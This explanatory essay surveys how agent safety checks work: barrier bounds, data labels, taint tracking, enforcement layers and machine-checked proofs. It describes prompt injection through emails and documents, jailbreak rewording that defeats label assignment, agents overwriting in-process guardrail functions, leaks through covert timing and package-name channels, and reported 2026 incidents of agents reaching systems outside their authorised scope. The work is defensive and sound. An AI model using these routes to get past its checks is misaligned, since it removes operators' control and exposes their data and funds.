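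For a real machine, a probabilistic guarantee therefore usually covers a limited time. Suppose a hovering drone is 20 centimetres from a wall, and each step moves it at random by up to 3 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and no average drift. Kaypak and colleagues use a bound from earlier work that puts the risk of hitting the wall at no more than 0.4% over 20 steps, 18% over 100 and 82% over 1,000. The real risk over 100 steps is about 4%. They also add a bound for bell-curve noise, which has no maximum size, and it gives about 21% over 100 steps. All these figures depend on the assumed probabilities, which can become wrong if, for example, the weather changes.

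A proof about a learned barrier covers only the learned set, so the claim that the real system is safe depends on tests. If 300 independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence, as long as later conditions resemble the tests. The AEGIS robot arm needed such tests too, because its proof covered the fitted ellipsoids, not the real obstacles.

### Software and people without equations

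These remedies assume that someone can at least name the variables. Naming them is much harder when the agent has a command line and an email account. One command can start any program on the machine, and the effect of an email depends on who reads it and what they do next. Other people and agents also adapt to the rules. On this view, no adequate model of such an environment exists, and a proof based on a model gives people unwarranted confidence.

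Marín and Chaudhary don't go that far, but they argue that an agent can act within its permissions at every step and still become unsafe. They build on viability theory, which studies the states from which a system can stay within its limits forever. Their rule allows an action x only if

$$S(x) \;\ge\; \hat B(x) + \varepsilon$$

S(x) scores how well the agent can handle the action, based on the evidence, and B̂(x) is an estimated bound on the risk that the layer can't observe. The estimate rises if the agent's behaviour drifts from its usual pattern, if the system treats groups of people differently, or if a series of actions matches a known pattern of abuse. The number ε is a safety margin. Each stage of the check can only make the decision stricter.

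The rule guarantees much less than the barrier condition it resembles. No proof connects these scores to actual harm, whereas a distance of 20 centimetres from a wall has a known relation to hitting it. Marín and Chaudhary conjecture that their three kinds of hidden risk cover the documented failures, but they name deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, as a possible exception. They prove that the system always has a permitted action, but the proof relies on being able to stop the agent, which isn't safe for a moving car. They report no measurements of how well the method works, so for now their work provides a design for a monitor but no evidence of safety.

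Others would reply that limiting one quantity doesn't require a model of the whole world. Payments can be modeled with subtraction, permissions are entries in a table, and a rate limit needs only a counter and a clock. Khan's results support this for the cost of calling language models. A budget program that reserved money before each call had no overruns in 382 live sessions. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates did equally well.

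Even this narrow guarantee holds only if the estimate is never too low, the provider respects the limit on output length and reports its charges truthfully, and prices don't rise during the session. Khan notes that reasoning models break the condition on output length, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the limit doesn't cover. These conditions are specific enough for an operator to check, unlike the claim that a model of an entire office is complete.

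The narrow view is the stronger one, as long as nobody takes the guarantee to cover more than it does. A daily cap limits the damage from any fraud that has to go through the firm's account, including frauds nobody has imagined, because the layer only has to add up payments. It doesn't prevent a false promise to a customer or a contract signed by email. The firm can make narrow limits cover more harms by removing some of the assistant's tools. If the assistant can order goods only through a purchasing tool with its own budget, and suppliers know that an email from the assistant is not an order, the spending model covers far more of what can go wrong. The assistant will then lose some useful abilities, such as accepting a good offer by email before it expires.

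## What the labels must get right, and why no action may bypass the check

A label guarantee depends on correct labels, just as a barrier guarantee depends on an accurate system model. Errors can enter at every stage of the data's path, from the first label on a source to the final action.

### Who writes the first labels

Taint tracking only passes labels on, so someone has to assign the first ones. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that assigns them using a list of file-name patterns. A file that matches several patterns gets the join of their labels, and a file that matches none gets a default label. In the paper's running example, a company's server inventory is sensitive and every other file is public.

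The default label matters most for files nobody thought to label. Suppose the owner labels "ledger.xlsx" as secret, and the accountant saves a copy as "ledger-old.xlsx" on another computer before uploading it. The enforcement layer never saw the copying, so the new file gets the default label. If that default is public, the assistant may email the file to anyone. Making the default secret prevents this, but it also stops the assistant from sending out a new price list until someone labels it public. The owner notices the blocked price list the same day, but may never find out about a leaked ledger. For integrity labels, the cautious default is untrusted.

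Labels can also be too coarse. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and tells the colleague why. The model discloses too much detail even though no attacker is involved.

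A single label for the whole calendar would either allow this email or block every email about a meeting. Separate labels for each event's time and title are better, but they aren't enough, because once the agent has read the private title, its whole context is private and the layer blocks even a harmless email about the new time. The title has to stay out of the context, for example by being stored in a variable, as in FIDES. Doshi and colleagues similarly suggest masking unrelated events before the agent writes the email.

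A developer can work out which labels an agent needs with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk fields. It looks for harm that arises when parts interact, even if each part works correctly. The developer lists everyone the agent affects, including the colleague, and what each of them values. Harm to any of these values is a possible loss, such as the disclosure of private information. The developer then looks for behaviour that could cause the loss and writes a rule against it. For the calendar agent, one such rule is that an email must exclude all data private to its recipient. To enforce this rule, the layer needs a label on each event detail showing who may know it.

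Not every rule from this analysis suits an enforcement layer. Another rule requires the agent to notify every attendee directly after each change, but a layer can't guarantee that, just as it can't guarantee a confirmation after every payment.

Doshi and colleagues propose getting many of the labels from the tools, by requiring each tool to state what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far one can trust its output. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, currently makes such descriptions optional. A label could also be "unsure", in which case the layer would ask the user. Because a dishonest tool could describe its own output as verified, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels.

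All of this is a proposal, and Doshi and colleagues have not built the enforcement layer. They checked a small formal model with Alloy, a program that searches every possible run up to a set length. Alloy found leaks when the model lacked the rules, but none when the rules were included. This check can't test whether a developer would think of the right hazards.

### What a tool's output depends on

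Suppose a "customer summary" tool takes a name and returns a paragraph based on the ledger. If the tool's declaration lists the name as its only input, the layer labels the paragraph public and lets the assistant send it to a stranger. *Agenra* (2026), a permission language for agents with a machine-verified core, lists such declarations among its trusted assumptions, along with the tools' actual behaviour. The core processes only the declaration, so its proofs can't reveal that a declaration is false.

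Nobody can write the declaration for a command line in advance, because one command can start a program that reads any file. Tether instead runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system and records the system calls, the program's requests to the operating system to open files, write data or use the network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request. If the policy allows the actions, Tether keeps the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

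System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not what it did with the data in between. Tether therefore assumes that anything a program has read may end up in what it writes next. If a script reads a.txt and then writes b.txt, b.txt gets the label of a.txt, even if the script wrote only today's date. Tracking labels this way lets Tether allow an agent to upload report.txt at first, but block the same command after the agent has copied the server inventory into that file.

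The same caution causes false alarms. A search through all folders opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether counts the agent as having read them. In tests by Sistla and colleagues, Tether stopped 74 harmless runs, 17 of them because of such reads.

### Labels that outlast a conversation

Many agents shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary. The summary must carry the join of the labels of all the messages it replaces. If the software drops those labels along with the messages, a stranger's email becomes trusted text once it is summarized.

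Stored data raises the same issue. NeuroTaint, the tracker from *Ghost in the Agent*, saves labels alongside each stored item and writes its record of sources to disk when a session ends. In one test case, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report a few days later. NeuroTaint restores the label when the agent retrieves the forecast, so the report is still linked to its source.

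NeuroTaint then tries to determine whether the source influenced the action. It first checks the action's text for traces of the source, such as a unique code it had added to the source, shared wording or a similar meaning. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral. This second step can catch a web page that made the agent choose a different tool, even if none of the page's words appear in the call.

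NeuroTaint's developers tested it on 400 scenarios that they had built from 20 agent frameworks. Data from the source influenced the action in 200 of them. NeuroTaint found about 187 of these flows (93.5% recall) and raised about 16 false alarms (92.1% precision). Its combined score for precision and recall was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. This comparison probably favours NeuroTaint, because the benchmark contains exactly the kinds of flow that its design targets.

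NeuroTaint also works from logs after the run, so it blocks nothing. An enforcement layer can adopt its storage method, which requires no guessing. Using the second part to remove labels would be a mistake, because the 13 or so flows it missed would then pass as harmless. If every retrieved item keeps its label, the layer refuses more legitimate actions but misses none of these flows.

### Labels passed between agents

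When several agents share a task, each may see only a harmless part of it. One agent reads a password, another rewrites the text, and a third emails it to an outsider. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with labels that travel between agents. A language model first labels the original request from a fixed list of seven, such as "credential access" and "external send". Code then copies the labels onto every message, delegated task and retrieved document.

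Irreversible actions, such as sending data out or deleting it, must wait until SafeFlow has reconstructed the whole workflow. Fixed rules then release an action only if the task requires it and its target is authorised. The model can supply evidence, but its explanations can't remove a label.

Across four benchmarks of harmful tasks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from about 95% to 91%. When only three of the seven labels could pass between agents, the attack success rate rose to 22.8%. The checks on individual actions stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that labels must be kept at each handover. Using 14 labels instead of seven reduced the attack success rate to 8.9% but raised the share of harmless tasks stopped from 5.9% to 7.4%.

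SafeFlow is a useful filter, but the remaining 12.7% is far above what a label guarantee should allow. Its rules are deterministic once the labels are fixed, but a model assigns the first labels and reconstructs the context. If the model overlooks a risk in the request, no later rule applies to that risk. Dai and colleagues also tested attacks designed to hide the labels, split the task further or disguise the tools, and on average 22.7% of these succeeded.

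### Releases that an attacker can steer

Most offices have to release some secrets. Suppose the owner lets the assistant tell each supplier what the firm owes it. A stranger writes from a new address, claims to be the firm's courier and asks for the balance. If the release rule takes the courier's address from this email, the stranger learns the balance, but if it takes the address from the ledger, the balance goes to the real courier, who wasn't expecting it.

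An attacker can also change what a rule releases. For example, a rule might let every payee see the reference text on its payment. An attacker could then hide instructions in an email to make the assistant write a customer's debt into that text. The layer can prevent this by generating the text from the invoice number, instead of letting the assistant write it. A release rule should take both the recipient and the content from data that outsiders can't influence.

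SafeFlow's tests give some idea of how much false claims help attackers. When Dai and colleagues hid a false authorisation in a retrieved document, the share of successful attacks rose from 12.7% to 15.4%, the largest increase among the three kinds of injected text they tried. Tether's tests don't cover false claims, because its policy contains no declassification or endorsement.

A person who approves releases can be misled too. *Agenra* checks that an approval exists and lets the agent use it only once, but it can't check whether the reviewer judged correctly. A reviewer who reads only the assistant's account of a request may approve something different from what the assistant will send. The layer should therefore show the reviewer the actual recipient and data.

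### Errors, refusals and delays

A covert channel passes information through something nobody intended for communication. Error messages are a simple example. If the bank's tool replies "insufficient funds", that reply depends on the balance, so it needs the ledger's label. A layer that labels only successful results would let the assistant forward this message to a supplier.

Refusals can reveal secrets even when the tracking works as designed. Suppose a script reads the server inventory and copies it into report.txt only if a certain server is in the inventory. The agent then tries to upload report.txt. Under its rules for updating labels, Tether refuses the upload if the script copied the inventory and allows it otherwise. An outsider who receives the file therefore learns that the server isn't in the inventory. This is Fenton's leak through a shared variable in a new setting. Sistla and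 colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't precisely guarantee noninterference.

Timing can also carry information. Suppose the assistant may send a supplier a fixed receipt even when its context contains secrets. If it can send each receipt either immediately or a minute later, ten receipts can carry ten bits, enough to encode any whole number from 0 to 1,023. The firm could close this channel by sending all receipts on the hour, though some would go out almost an hour late. Few agent systems take such measures. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, protect secret-key comparisons against timing attacks, but they state that their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through patterns of allowed and refused actions.

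### Why the model shouldn't decide the labels

If the agent's own model decides whether a text is secret or a request suspicious, an attacker can change its answer by rewording the message, as in Ray's tests of judges. A label that code looks up by source stays the same when the message is reworded. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, found that when the model had to recognise which requests needed a consent check, three attacks without any prompt injection leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items.

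SafeFlow shows a similar weakness. Rewording harmful requests with a known jailbreak method raised its attack rate from 12.7% to 32.3%, although the rules hadn't changed.

Sistla and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. They gave Tether's rules and labels, written as text, to Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each proposed command. Auto Mode caught 307 of 344 attacks, while Tether caught all 344. However, Auto Mode stopped slightly fewer harmless runs, 3.5% compared with Tether's 4.7%, and the comparison included only the kinds of attack that Tether can model.

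When a rule needs a model's judgement, a safe way to use the model is to let it add restrictions but never remove them. The label from the source then still applies if the model overlooks a secret, and the firm loses some time if the model wrongly marks a public text as secret.

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

Correct labels don't help if the assistant can pay someone without going through the check. Many guardrail libraries run inside the agent's own program. Dobrin and Chmiel point out that an agent that can run Python code there can replace the checking function with one that always returns "allowed", or call a tool that the library doesn't cover. The enforcement layer should therefore be a separate program that the agent can't modify, and every action should have to go through it.

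The most practical way to make the assistant act only through the enforcement layer is to give that layer alone the credentials. If only the enforcement layer has the bank password, the assistant can't log in by itself. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for verifiable records of agent actions, shows that the record of actions is complete if only the component that executes them holds the credentials. But an assistant that can read the owner's inbox might request a bank password reset and open the link, so inbox access can amount to a bank credential.

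An action must also not go ahead if the layer crashes, takes too long or returns an answer that the calling program can't verify. In Dobrin and Chmiel's design, the agent doesn't start if it can't reach the check, and it stops taking consequential actions if it loses contact for too long. An attacker can still halt the agent by overloading the check, but can't get an unchecked action through that way. A moving robot's fallback, such as braking, must therefore work without the check.

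The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The smaller it is, the less there is to verify. An external check keeps the language model out of it, but a lot of ordinary software remains. Tether's trusted computing base includes the operating system's kernel, the recording of system calls, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, the program that infers data flows, and the proof software.

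### What two systems have proved

Tether and the Unfireable Safety Kernel both advertise machine-checked proofs, but they prove quite different things.

| | Tether | Unfireable Safety Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by machine | How policies combine; seven properties of one policy with 24 rules | That the agent's side refuses when it has lost contact with the check |
| Tested | Inferring data flows from system calls; blocking recorded attacks | Forged and replayed permissions; attempts to rewrite protected components |
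| Outside the proof | First labels, operating system, sandbox, proxy, flow inference | Policy decisions, signatures, log, network layout, custody of the operator's key |

The proof assistant Lean checks Tether's proofs, which concern the rules. For example, they show that adding a permissive rule can never override an existing rule's refusal. The seven properties apply to runs of any length. Two of them are that an agent that starts without secret data never gets any into its context, and that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can no longer gain administrator rights. A language model helps write these proofs, which is harmless because Lean rejects faulty proofs.

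The proofs apply to the flows that Tether infers, but the inference itself isn't proved correct. Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get around the monitor. The agent initially succeeded in 40% of its attempts, partly because Tether missed hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of fixes, the rate fell to zero. The proofs about the rules were valid even for the version that let those attacks through, because they don't depend on the inference.

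Sistla and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. These are good results, but the selection was favourable because it included only runs whose actions Tether can trace and model. That leaves out background processes and database queries, which Tether can block altogether but can't yet track the data inside. The team also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so the results may be worse on unfamiliar tasks. They estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no label rule can make, such as whether a change to a permitted file is malicious.

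The Unfireable Safety Kernel is a separate program that authorises each action. Its proof of real code covers a small function on the agent's side, called a circuit breaker, which decides whether to send a request after earlier ones have failed. The function has three states and two yes-or-no inputs, which give twelve cases. Dobrin and Chmiel also include a test of all twelve, which establishes the same facts as the proof. A second proof, of a simplified model of the gates, shows that if a gate set to refuse on failure lets an action through, then the check allowed the action and the connection worked.

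Neither proof shows that the check allows the right actions. For example, an empty list of patterns for a path allows everything on that path. The kernel treats setting an empty list as a privileged change, but an operator who does so by mistake removes the restriction without invalidating any proof.

In the main test, an adversarial program tried to rewrite the protected parts of a self-modifying AI system. The kernel refused all 704 attempts and allowed 296 harmless changes. With the kill switch on, it refused another 300 changes, including harmless ones. None of the 6,240 authorisation requests in a separate campaign bypassed the kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel designed both the kernel and the attacks, and no outside team has tried to break it. They assumed, without testing, that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key. They also didn't confirm that the permitted changes took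 effect.

As a safeguard beyond the proofs, the kernel records each allowed action in a log that also requires a signature from a key the kernel doesn't hold. If someone takes over the kernel, an outside auditor can detect the false permissions, though perhaps too late to stop a fraudulent payment.

Tether has the stronger evidence about which data flows a policy permits, and the Unfireable Safety Kernel has the more careful design for what happens when the check is unreachable or compromised. An operator who combined the two systems would still have to assign the initial labels correctly.

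### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents under test had reached systems outside their authorised scope. These incidents show that agents can find and use routes their operators left open, such as OpenAI's shared package service.

The agents in these incidents had a route around their restrictions, and nobody tested a complete enforcement layer in those runs. The incidents therefore don't show whether a complete layer would have stopped the agents. They also don't show how often agents escape, because reports of escapes leave out the runs in which agents stayed within their limits.

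An operator can look for similar routes by listing every service that can send a request on the agent's behalf, such as a package downloader or a program that previews links. The enforcement layer has to receive each full request, including the address, before the service sends it. Otherwise, the agent can leak a secret by requesting a package with the secret in its name.
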